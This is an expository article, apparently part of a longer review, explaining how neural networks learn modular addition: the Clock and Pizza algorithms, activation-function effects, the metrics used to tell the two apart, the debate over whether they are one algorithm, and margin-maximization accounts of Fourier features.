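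As the weights grow, this lead grows too, and softmax gives the correct answer nearly all the probability. With p = 23, if the correct answer's logit is at least 10 above every other, the 22 wrong answers share at most 0.1% of the probability. He and colleagues' network can therefore reach a very low loss without removing the false peaks.

The three waves also combine into a single expression:

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

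The first factor is never negative, and for odd p it is never exactly zero. Each frequency therefore favours the right answer, but how strongly depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b. When $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ are nearly half a turn apart, frequency k contributes almost nothing, and the answer depends on the other frequencies. (A similar dependence on a − b is typical of the Pizza algorithm, which averages two points on a circle.) Adding up the unevenly weighted frequencies produces the false peaks.

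### From squares to ReLU

The formula for the false peaks assumes squared activations, equal numbers of neurons per frequency and perfect cancellation. He and colleagues trained the network with ReLU because squared activations often made training unstable, with a few fast-growing neurons dominating the output.

To test whether the difference matters, they replaced the activation function after training and left the weights unchanged. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ or $e^x$ in place of ReLU. With $x$ or $x^3$, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing among 23 answers.

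The even spread of phases accounts for this result. Increasing $\varphi$ by half a turn reverses the sign of a neuron's input, but it increases $2\varphi$ by a full turn, so the output weights stay the same. For nearly every neuron there is thus another with the opposite input and the same output weights. Their activations add up to $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. For x and $x^3$ that sum is always zero. For ReLU it is the absolute value of x, which, like $x^2$, grows in both directions. Averaging ReLU neurons over an even spread of shared phases gives a multiple of

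$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

so the right answer comes out on top at each frequency here too.

Gromov had observed that the handwritten weights, with separate phases for the two inputs, also work with ReLU if the network is wide enough, but had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* supplies one for any odd prime p. Write s for half the sum of the angles A and B, and t for half their difference. Since $\cos A + \cos B = 2\cos s\cos t$, averaging the neuron's activation over t gives $(2/\pi)|\cos s|$. Multiplying by the output weight and averaging over s then leaves

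$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

or about 0.135 times the useful wave, compared with 0.5 for squared activations. The right answer therefore has the highest expected score. As the number of neurons grows, the actual scores settle towards the expected ones, and the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1.

The proof guarantees little for networks of realistic size. For p = 97, its bound guarantees nothing until the network has about 4.7 billion neurons. One reason is that the proposition allows every neuron to have the same frequency, and then the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) explicitly constructs a ReLU network that adds two inputs with 36p neurons, or 3,492 for p = 97.

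Far fewer are enough in practice. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks for p = 97 with random phases and evenly distributed frequencies, and measured their accuracy without training them. The last column is for networks whose input weights are square waves, which take only the values 1 and −1.

| Neurons | Squared activation, cosine weights | ReLU, cosine weights | ReLU, square-wave input weights |
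|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 96 | 99.7% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| 192 | 100% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With cosine weights, ReLU needs roughly three times as many neurons as squaring does for similar accuracy.

Swaroop tried square waves because they appeared in trained networks. In networks with 256 ReLU neurons that had learned from 30% of the addition table, most neurons' input weights were close to one of two values and switched abruptly between them. Swaroop suggests that training favours this shape because it is more accurate with ReLU. The table of results is consistent with that explanation but isn't direct evidence about training. A square wave of frequency k consists of a cosine of frequency k plus weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on. He et al. found weak traces of the same odd multiples in the input weights of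 their own ReLU networks, so the two sets of networks may differ mainly in how strong these extra waves are.

The phase rule held in Swaroop's networks regardless of the shape of the waves. In neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase almost exactly equaled the sum of the two input phases. Switching off the other neurons changed accuracy by 0.04 percentage points on average. Swaroop also rebuilt all the weights as perfect cosines of equal size, keeping only each neuron's frequency and three phases. The rebuilt networks got 99.96% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% for the originals.

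## How does the Pizza algorithm differ from the Clock?

In the ReLU network of He and colleagues, a frequency contributes less to the right answer when the two inputs lie far apart on its circle. The Clock algorithm's scores don't vary with this distance, because they depend only on a + b − c. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in transformers and concluded that the networks were using two different algorithms. They gave the name Pizza to the one that depends on the distance between the inputs.

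"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer transformers for p = 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Model A has constant attention, so each head gives a and b the same fixed weight whatever their values. The models are otherwise the same, with embeddings of 128 numbers, four heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and each learned from 80% of the 3,481 cells in the table. Model A uses the Pizza and Model B uses the Clock. (One sentence in the paper swaps them.) As the attention setting moves from constant to ordinary, the trained networks shift from the Pizza to the Clock.

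### Averaging two points on a circle

Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w stands for $w_k$. The Clock adds the angles to get another point on the circle, while the Pizza averages the two points to get a point inside the circle. Model A can do little else at this stage, because constant attention only adds the two embeddings with fixed weights.

The midpoint is

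$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket on the right gives a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the factor in front of it depends only on their difference. The factor's absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative sign puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. This holds even when a sum wraps around, because adding p to a + b turns the direction by a whole number of half-turns, which leaves the line unchanged.

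On a twelve-hour clock with frequency 1, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The table gives the midpoints for six sums.

| Sum mod 12 | Angles of the inputs | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180°, 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 330°, 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | none | 0 |
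| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60°, 240° | none | 0 |

The first four midpoints lie on the line through the centre at 15 and 195 degrees. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, 15 degrees from the next. Assigning each point in the circle to its nearest line divides the circle into 24 slices, two opposite ones for each answer, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

The method fails for the last two pairs. The inputs in each pair lie directly opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint therefore doesn't determine whether the answer is 8 or 10.

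### From the midpoint to a score

The line for each answer lies at half the answer's angle. For example, the answer 1 is at 30 degrees and its line is at 15 degrees. The network therefore has to double the midpoint's angle to get the answer's angle. Doubling also gives the same result for both ends of a line, because 15 and 195 degrees become 30 and 390 degrees, which are the same angle.

Absolute values can do this approximately, because

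$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

Both sides equal 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates X and Y, applying this approximation to its direction gives

$$|X|-|Y| \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b).$$

Measuring the midpoint along axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine:

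$$\frac{|X+Y|-|X-Y|}{\sqrt2} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin w(a+b).$$

The output weights then turn these two quantities into scores in the same way as in the Clock:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 6 + 7 on the twelve-hour clock, the two quantities are 0.68 and 0.35. The right answer, 1, scores 0.77 and the next-best answer, 0, scores 0.68. For 10 + 3, the quantities are 0.18 and 0.09, and answers 1 and 0 score 0.21 and 0.18. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead is 0.023 instead of 0.085.

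A ReLU network can compute an absolute value with just two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values are enough for the Pizza because it only needs the midpoint. The Clock needs cos w(a + b) at full amplitude for every pair, and no function of the midpoint can supply that, because 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and the products must come from a part of the network with access to more than the midpoint, such as ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the inputs.

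Zhong and colleagues prove more generally that any weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike equals $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times a function of a + b. The logits therefore depend on the distance between a and b however the later layers read the midpoint, so the researchers identify the Pizza by this pattern rather than by one particular circuit. A network could, for instance, measure how far the midpoint lies along each candidate's line. The researchers rarely saw this, and it would produce a different pattern of logits for the wrong answers.

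They also analyzed a network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two layers of ReLU neurons. When they removed the second layer's ReLU, the network still got every answer right, and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 · 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 · 10⁻⁷. Most neurons in the first layer each worked on a single circle. For one circle, they studied 44 neurons by feeding in the points (cos t, sin t) and adding up the outputs with the learned weights for one of the circle's two output directions. The total closely matched 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave with the doubled angle. The trained network performs the step that the formula requires, but it uses 44 neurons where the handwritten version needs only two absolute values.

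In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues examined the neurons of a constant-attention transformer trained for the same modulus. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the phases were spread roughly evenly, as He and colleagues later found in their network without attention. Averaging ReLU neurons over such phases gives the Pizza formula, so both networks use the Pizza algorithm.

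### One circle at a time

For odd p, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but with p = 59 the distance factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ still falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite. A network can compensate by using several circles, because inputs that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. Model A has three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 (equivalent to 15). If a and b differ by 26, the distance factor is 0.027 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

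Zhong and colleagues tested this by circle isolation. They calculated the embedding's principal components, the directions along which the embeddings of the 59 numbers vary most, and kept only two at a time. In both models the numbers then formed a circle. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles (the first six components), it got 91.4% right. Model B got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b. Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% as the accuracy of Model A's three main circles, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 91.4%.

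They then compared Model A's logits on each isolated circle with both formulas, using all 205,379 logits, 59 for each pair of inputs.

| Frequency of the circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance in a network's logits even if they followed the Pizza formula exactly. Its 75% for Model A therefore doesn't mean that the model is three-quarters Clock. The convincing result is that the Pizza formula leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

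### Accompanying pizzas

For each of its three main circles, Model A also has a circle with twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles all the angles, so two numbers that are half a turn apart on the main circle land at the same point on the accompanying one. This means the accompanying circle works best for the pairs that the main circle handles worst.

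On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are both at 60 degrees when the frequency is 2, so their midpoint is also at 60 degrees, at the full distance of 1 from the centre. The opposite point is at 240 degrees, the angle of the right answer, 8, on the original circle. For 2 + 8, the midpoint is at 120 degrees and the opposite point is at 300 degrees, the angle of 10 on the original circle.

In general, with w still standing for the main circle's angular step, the midpoint on the accompanying circle is cos w(a − b) times the point at the angle w(a + b). Reversing its sign and comparing it with the main circle's angle for c gives the score

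$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This calculation involves no absolute value, because the embedding already contains the doubled angles. The formula explains 97.2 to 97.7% of the variance in Model A's logits when only an accompanying circle remains. But it is useful only in combination with the main circle, because when a = b its first factor is −1, which gives the right answer the lowest score. This is probably why the three accompanying circles reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own.

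Together, the two kinds of circle can come close to the Clock. The Pizza's distance factor is itself a sum of waves:

$$\left|\cos\frac{x}{2}\right| = 0.64 + 0.42\cos x - 0.08\cos 2x + \dots, \qquad x = w(a-b).$$

An accompanying circle 0.42 times as strong as the main one would cancel the cos x term. The combined factor would then stay between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, whereas the main circle's factor alone varies between 0 and 1.

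It is less clear how much trained networks benefit from this. Zhong and colleagues found that removing all three accompanying circles from the trained Model A lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another constant-attention network, 600 epochs into training, removing one accompanying circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. They conjecture that these circles form early to compensate for the opposite pairs, and that weight decay later makes them unimportant. Yip and colleagues give the circles a larger role, reporting that the logits of supposed Pizza networks look more like the Clock's than the Pizza algorithm predicts and attributing this to the doubled frequencies.

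These findings can both be true. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer's logit exceeds the right answer's, so a circle can change the logits considerably without affecting accuracy. The 99% fits also aren't evidence against Yip and colleagues, because isolating a main circle removes its accompanying circle from the embedding.

### Two metrics

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. The first, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a logit responds in the same way to changes in the two embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each number in that embedding changes. If $Q_{abc}$ is the logit of candidate c for the inputs a and b, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are their embeddings, the metric is

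$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

Here S is a random set of 100 triples, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

Model A's score is weak evidence about its algorithm, because constant attention almost guarantees a high score. Apart from a skip connection that carries b's embedding separately, the neurons receive only the sum of the embeddings of a and b, so nearly any algorithm in this network would have symmetric gradients. Model B's score is stronger evidence. For the Clock formula on one circle, the two gradients point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages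 to zero over all pairs. Model B's score of 33% is much closer to zero than to 100%, but the model isn't a pure Clock.

The second metric, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of the right answers. Write $L_{a,b}$ for the logit that the network gives to a + b when the inputs are a and b. For each difference d, one takes the standard deviation of this logit over the p pairs with that difference. The metric is the average of these standard deviations, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs:

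$$q = \frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\text{std}\,(L_{a,a+d}\mid a)}{\text{std}\,(L_{a,b}\mid a,b)}.$$

The value of q is 0 if the difference between the inputs completely determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and near 1 if the difference hardly helps to predict it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

Distance irrelevance is undefined for a perfect Clock, which would give every right answer the same logit, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes how it departs from a perfect Clock. On isolated circles, its logits for right answers varied with a + b, which Zhong and colleagues had not expected. They conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without error, so that pairs with the same sum land on the same point, and that the last step then scores some of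 these points higher than others.

When the metrics disagree, Zhong and colleagues (2023) treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) recomputed both metrics using every input pair and every triple, and found that neither metric always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. They dispute that the two kinds of network use different algorithms.

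### The same weakness with squared activations

The false peaks at 2a and 2b, which He and colleagues derived for squared activations, have the same cause as the Pizza's trouble with opposite pairs. With squared activations, each frequency's average contribution is the Clock's score multiplied by $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, the square of the Pizza's distance factor. This makes the contribution even weaker for distant pairs, so for 10 + 3 on the twelve-hour clock, the factor is 0.07 instead of 0.26.

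Since $\cos^2(x/2)$ equals $\tfrac12(1+\cos x)$, the same contribution can be written as

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(1+\cos w(a-b)\bigr)\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The term cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c) causes both problems. At a single frequency, it makes the score depend on the distance between the inputs. It also equals half the sum of the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c, so summing it over all frequencies produces the false peaks. With ReLU, these are about a third as high as the true peak, compared with half as high with squares, because the expansion of the Pizza's distance factor has 0.42 cos x next to a constant of 0.64.

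Gromov's handwritten network avoids both problems because its neurons have separate phases for a and b, so they receive more than the midpoint. It produces the Clock's score without attention.

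## What decides the algorithm, and are the algorithms really different?

Gromov's network produces the Clock's scores without attention, so attention can't be the only thing that decides which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied their networks' amount of attention, width, depth and way of combining the two inputs to see what affected the choice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm.

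### Attention rate and width

The attention rate, α, sets how much a transformer uses its learned attention. If a head's learned attention gives an input a weight of m, the head uses αm + (1 − α) instead. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary attention, and setting α = 0 gives every input a weight of 1.

Unequal attention weights help with the pairs on which the Pizza algorithm fails. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre. If a head's attention to a follows the wave that Nanda and colleagues found, ½ + γ(cos wa − cos wb), with γ = ¼, the head gives the inputs in 1 + 7 shares of 0.93 and 0.07, and their weighted average lies at (0.75, 0.43). For 2 + 8 the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the average lies at (0.25, 0.43), so later layers can distinguish the two pairs. With an attention rate of 0.1, the weighted sums for these pairs are a tenth as far from the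 centre and much harder to tell apart.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates, first at a width (embedding length) of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. At a width of 128, networks with low attention rates used the Pizza and those with high rates used the Clock. In wider networks, the switch from the Pizza to the Clock came at a higher attention rate.

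"The Clock and the Pizza" explains this as a competition between the linear layers and attention. Widening a network lengthens the vectors its linear layers act on, but each attention head still weights each input by a single number, so the linear layers gain more. This suggests that a wide enough network could learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. The paper reports that, after several attempts, training at a width of 1,024 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which is clearly a Pizza by the paper's metrics. The need for several attempts suggests that width and attention rate only make one algorithm more likely than the other.

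The boundary between the two algorithms isn't clean either. Zhong and colleagues describe the transition as both sharp and continuous, and suggest that intermediate networks use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with ordinary attention, they saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared.

### Adding or concatenating the inputs

How a network combines its inputs can matter as much as attention. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with no attention and a single layer of ReLU neurons. One added the embeddings of a and b, while the other concatenated them (placed them end to end). Concatenation produced very high distance irrelevance, which is typical of the Clock, and more non-circular embeddings. The researchers found this surprising and left it for future work.

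Gromov's solution suggests that this may be because concatenation lets each neuron have separate phases for a and b, as in his network, whereas a network that adds embeddings from a shared table applies the same weights to both. Adding embeddings from two different tables would also allow separate phases, but Zhong and colleagues found that this made little difference. In transformers with two tables, training often aligned the two sets of circles, so the phases could differ but didn't necessarily do so.

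Networks from two other studies fit this explanation. Sager and colleagues trained networks without attention on concatenated one-hot inputs, using 13 learning rules that led to grokking. (A learning rule combines a method for computing each neuron's error signal with a method for turning that signal into weight changes.) Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for all 13 rules. Some rules spread the computation over many more neurons than others, but none produced a Pizza.

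*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) studied a network that reads a, b and an equals sign in sequence, updating a hidden state of 256 numbers at each step. It treats a and b differently because it has already transformed a by the time it reads b. When trained on 30% of the table for p = 113, the network relied on six key frequencies. At each frequency, the relevant part of the final hidden state matched a combination of cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) with a relative error between 0.3% and 1.7%. The Pizza's distance factor would have produced a much larger error, so the Clock is the better description of this network.

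Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output layer. Removing any one left at least 99.4% of the answers correct. Removing four left 28.3% correct, and removing all six left 0.885%, the same as guessing at random among 113 answers.

### Embeddings that are not circles

The sweeps of attention rate and width left out most of the networks that learned the task, so the boundary they show between Pizza and Clock applies only to a minority. Zhong and colleagues included only networks with circular embeddings. They counted an embedding as circular if the strongest frequency in each of its first four principal components accounted for an average of at least 99.5% of that component's variation. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34.3% of those with one layer qualified, as did 10.0%, 11.6% and 6.1% of those with two, three and four layers.

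Some of the other embeddings looked like a line, and others like a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add, but McCracken and colleagues say they have. In a network for p = 91, they plotted pairs of principal components against each other. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, and two with different frequencies formed a looping Lissajous curve. On this account, the strange shapes come from plotting waves from different circles against each other.

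This is probably right for the curves in their plots, but it doesn't explain why so many networks failed the circularity test. The test looks at each component separately, so a network passes if every component is a pure wave, no matter which components one plots together. The networks that failed must have components that mix frequencies. The mixing may be harmless, since principal component analysis can return mixtures when two frequencies are almost equally strong. Neither paper establishes whether this accounts for the failures.

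### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about splitting one modular sum into several smaller ones.

The ordinary theorem applies when p is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 · 13. To add 50 and 60 mod 91, one can add their remainders on division by 7 and by 13. On division by 7, the inputs leave 1 and 4, so the answer leaves 5. On division by 13, they leave 11 and 8, which add up to 19, so the answer leaves 6. The numbers from 0 to 90 that leave 5 on division by 7 form a coset: 5, 12, 19 and so on up to 89. Those that leave 6 on division by 13 form another: 6, 19, 32, 45, 58, 71 and 84. The theorem guarantees that the two cosets share exactly one number, here 19, which is the answer.

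Waves can distinguish cosets. For p = 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 13. A wave of frequency 13 does the same for division by 7.

A prime p has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one frequency's circle. For example, on Model A's circle for frequency 17, where p = 59, adding 7 to a number moves it 7 · 17 = 119 steps, which is two full turns of 59 steps plus one step. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore next to each other on this circle and form an approximate coset.

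The same idea makes neurons of different frequencies comparable. Reading a wave of frequency 17 in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on turns it into a wave of frequency 1. (The paper's formula for this remapping multiplies by the frequency instead of the step, apparently by mistake.) McCracken and colleagues remapped neurons from Model A, Model B and a network without attention, and the results looked alike, but remapping turns any pure wave into one of frequency 1, so the resemblance shows only that all three neurons had nearly pure waves as input.

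### From approximate cosets to an answer

The proposed algorithm uses a few frequencies, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. Each frequency has neurons with different phases, so they respond to different approximate cosets. The output layer adds their contributions, and the right answer gets the largest total because every frequency contributes strongly to it.

McCracken and colleagues support this with a theorem about what they call simple neurons. Such a neuron adds a wave in a that peaks at s to a wave in b that peaks at t, and its output weights peak at s + t, as in Gromov's solution. If a is one step of 7 past s and b is two steps past t, then a + b is three steps past s + t. Both inputs are near the neuron's peaks, so it responds strongly, and the right answer is near its output peak, so it raises that answer's score. Their Theorem 4.4 states that simple neurons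 in the first layer activate on an approximate coset containing the right answer, and that neurons in later layers activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

The theorem is weaker than it seems. Every neuron with sinusoidal weights satisfies it, as noted in its proof, and the definition of an approximate coset allows any number of steps, up to the whole circle. An active neuron can also lower the right answer's score. Suppose a is at the peak of the neuron's first wave and b is 120 degrees from the peak of the second. The neuron's input is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. But the right answer is 120 degrees from the output peak, where the weight is −0.5, so the neuron subtracts from that answer's score. The network still gets the sum right because the other neurons' contributions outweigh this one's.

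The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths, with ten random seeds for each combination. In the networks without attention, they replaced the input to every neuron with fitted waves in a and b. For a large share of combinations, all ten networks still got every test answer right. In the transformers, such waves fitted the first layer well, but the later layers also needed waves in a + b. These results show that the networks can do without whatever the fitted waves leave out. Since the Clock and the Pizza both consist of waves, the results don't establish that they are one algorithm.

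If networks approximate the theorem, one might expect them to prefer exact cosets where these exist. McCracken and colleagues found this preference in all their architectures for p = 66, which is 2 · 3 · 11. Networks also needed fewer neurons at frequencies 22 and 33, which correspond to remainders on division by 3 and by 2. But 100,000 networks without attention trained on p = 91 showed no preference, and their frequencies were spread as evenly as for the prime 89.

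The paper treats both results as support. It takes the preference at 66 as a sign that networks tend to use the theorem, and the lack of one at 91 as a sign that networks do the same thing whether or not p is prime. The two results can't both be strong evidence for the same prediction. A simpler explanation for 66 may be that some of its circles have very few positions. The circle at frequency 33 has only two, one for even numbers and one for odd, while the smallest circle for 91 has seven.

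### One algorithm or two?

The case for a single algorithm depends on what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of connected points. One version may store the points in a linked list and another in a queue, but both follow the same plan. McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues look at the scores that each circle produces. The broader definition makes it possible to connect the circuits for modular addition with those for other tasks, such as the coset circuits that other researchers found in networks trained on permutations.

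The same group goes further in a later paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention each combine the two kinds of computation. The first-layer neurons have equal phases for a and b, as in the Pizza, and products of waves in a and b appear in later layers and in the logits, as in the Clock. They also compared the shapes of the representations using persistent homology, a method for detecting loops and holes in a set of points, and found them equivalent. In their view, this restores, at least for modular addition, the universality hypothesis that different networks arrive at the same internal solutions.

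Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns whether ordinary attention multiplies waves before they reach the neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast their fits, which contain no products, with those of Nanda and colleagues, which do. But Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' activations after ReLU, which creates products even when its input contains none, so both sets of fits can be correct. Two attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' network did multiply waves, and that evidence is harder to reconcile.

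Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) provide another example in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. They trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into a picture. Letters stood for the 23 numbers, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two numbers, a and b. Its attention weights and the values they multiplied both varied as waves at the same four frequencies. Products of waves in a and b already dominated the inputs to the neurons' nonlinear function. In this model at least, attention does the multiplying, as in the original account of the Clock.

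A defender of the distinction could also point to Model B, whose accuracy on a single circle didn't depend on the distance between the inputs. Waves in a and b with equal phases and strengths would give its neurons only the midpoint, so Model B must use other information, most likely the products formed by attention. A fit can miss these products and still explain nearly all of the variance, because they matter most for pairs whose waves nearly cancel.

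As with Model A's isolated circles, the wrong formula can still fit fairly well. When Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula, the other formula explained 0.81 of their variance. Comparing the two fits directly distinguishes the formulas better. Adding the Pizza's waves to a fit of the Clock's waves added 0.19 to the fraction of variance explained for artificial Pizza logits, but at most 0.0012 for the trained networks they tested this way.

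Sager and colleagues also have to decide which differences between networks count as differences in the algorithm. They would count a difference in the distance factor, but they don't count differences in how many neurons carry out the computation. They say all their networks use the same algorithm, although the Clock's waves explain only 42 to 90% of the variance in the logits.

The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem also has a weakness. In the theorem, each remainder leaves several possible answers, and only the combination identifies the right one. In the network, when p is prime, one circle already contains enough information to identify the answer, and adding the scores from further circles only increases its lead over the other candidates. This differs from eliminating candidates by intersecting sets, even if both methods end with the same number.

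Most of the dispute is nevertheless about the level of description. Both sides accept that these networks represent numbers as waves at a few frequencies and add up the results. At each frequency, the scores have roughly the form

$$F(a-b)\,\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

where F is constant for the Clock and is the distance factor for the Pizza. Calling this one algorithm is reasonable if the question is what the networks have in common, and the intermediate networks support that view. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, one has to know F. F explains why Model A, with only one circle left, failed at certain values of a − b, which the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem gives no reason to expect.

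## Why do trained networks settle on Fourier features?

The networks examined so far combine waves in different ways, but nearly all of them use waves. The usefulness of waves for addition doesn't fully explain why.

### The symmetry of the table

Adding s to the first input and t to the second always adds s + t to the answer. So shifting the addition table's rows by s, its columns by t and its answers by s + t leaves the table unchanged. Waves suit this symmetry because a shift changes only their phase.

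*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the shifts instead of assuming them. Suppose that shifting a list f by one place only multiplies it by a number ω, so that f(x + 1) = ωf(x). After p shifts the list is back where it started, which requires $\omega^p = 1$. Apart from a constant factor, the solutions are

$$f(x) = e^{iw_kx} = \cos(w_kx) + i\sin(w_kx).$$

A longer shift is a repeated shift by one place, so the same lists work for every shift.

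But the symmetry doesn't force a network to use waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that stores the table cell by cell, with two neurons for each cell whose outputs cancel for every other input. Shifting the inputs only changes which pair of neurons produces the output, so this network also respects the symmetry. Yet its weights contain all frequencies in equal strength. The same construction works for a table of random answers. Training also breaks the symmetry, because a shift usually moves some training cells onto withheld ones.

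### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues explain the Fourier features by proving that they give a network the largest margin possible for weights of a given size. The margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs of inputs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one.

Their network is the kind that Gromov solved by hand, with one layer of squaring neurons. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds $(u(a)+v(b))^2w(c)$ to the logit of c. Doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight, so a comparison of margins is fair only between networks of equal size. Morwani and colleagues measure size with the $L_{2,3}$ norm. If $\ell_i$ is the length of neuron i's list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), this norm is

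$$\left(\sum_i \ell_i^3\right)^{1/3}.$$

The theorem holds for any odd prime p, the full addition table and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113. The largest margin at norm 1 is then

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron has a single frequency, its three lists of weights are cosines of equal amplitude, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

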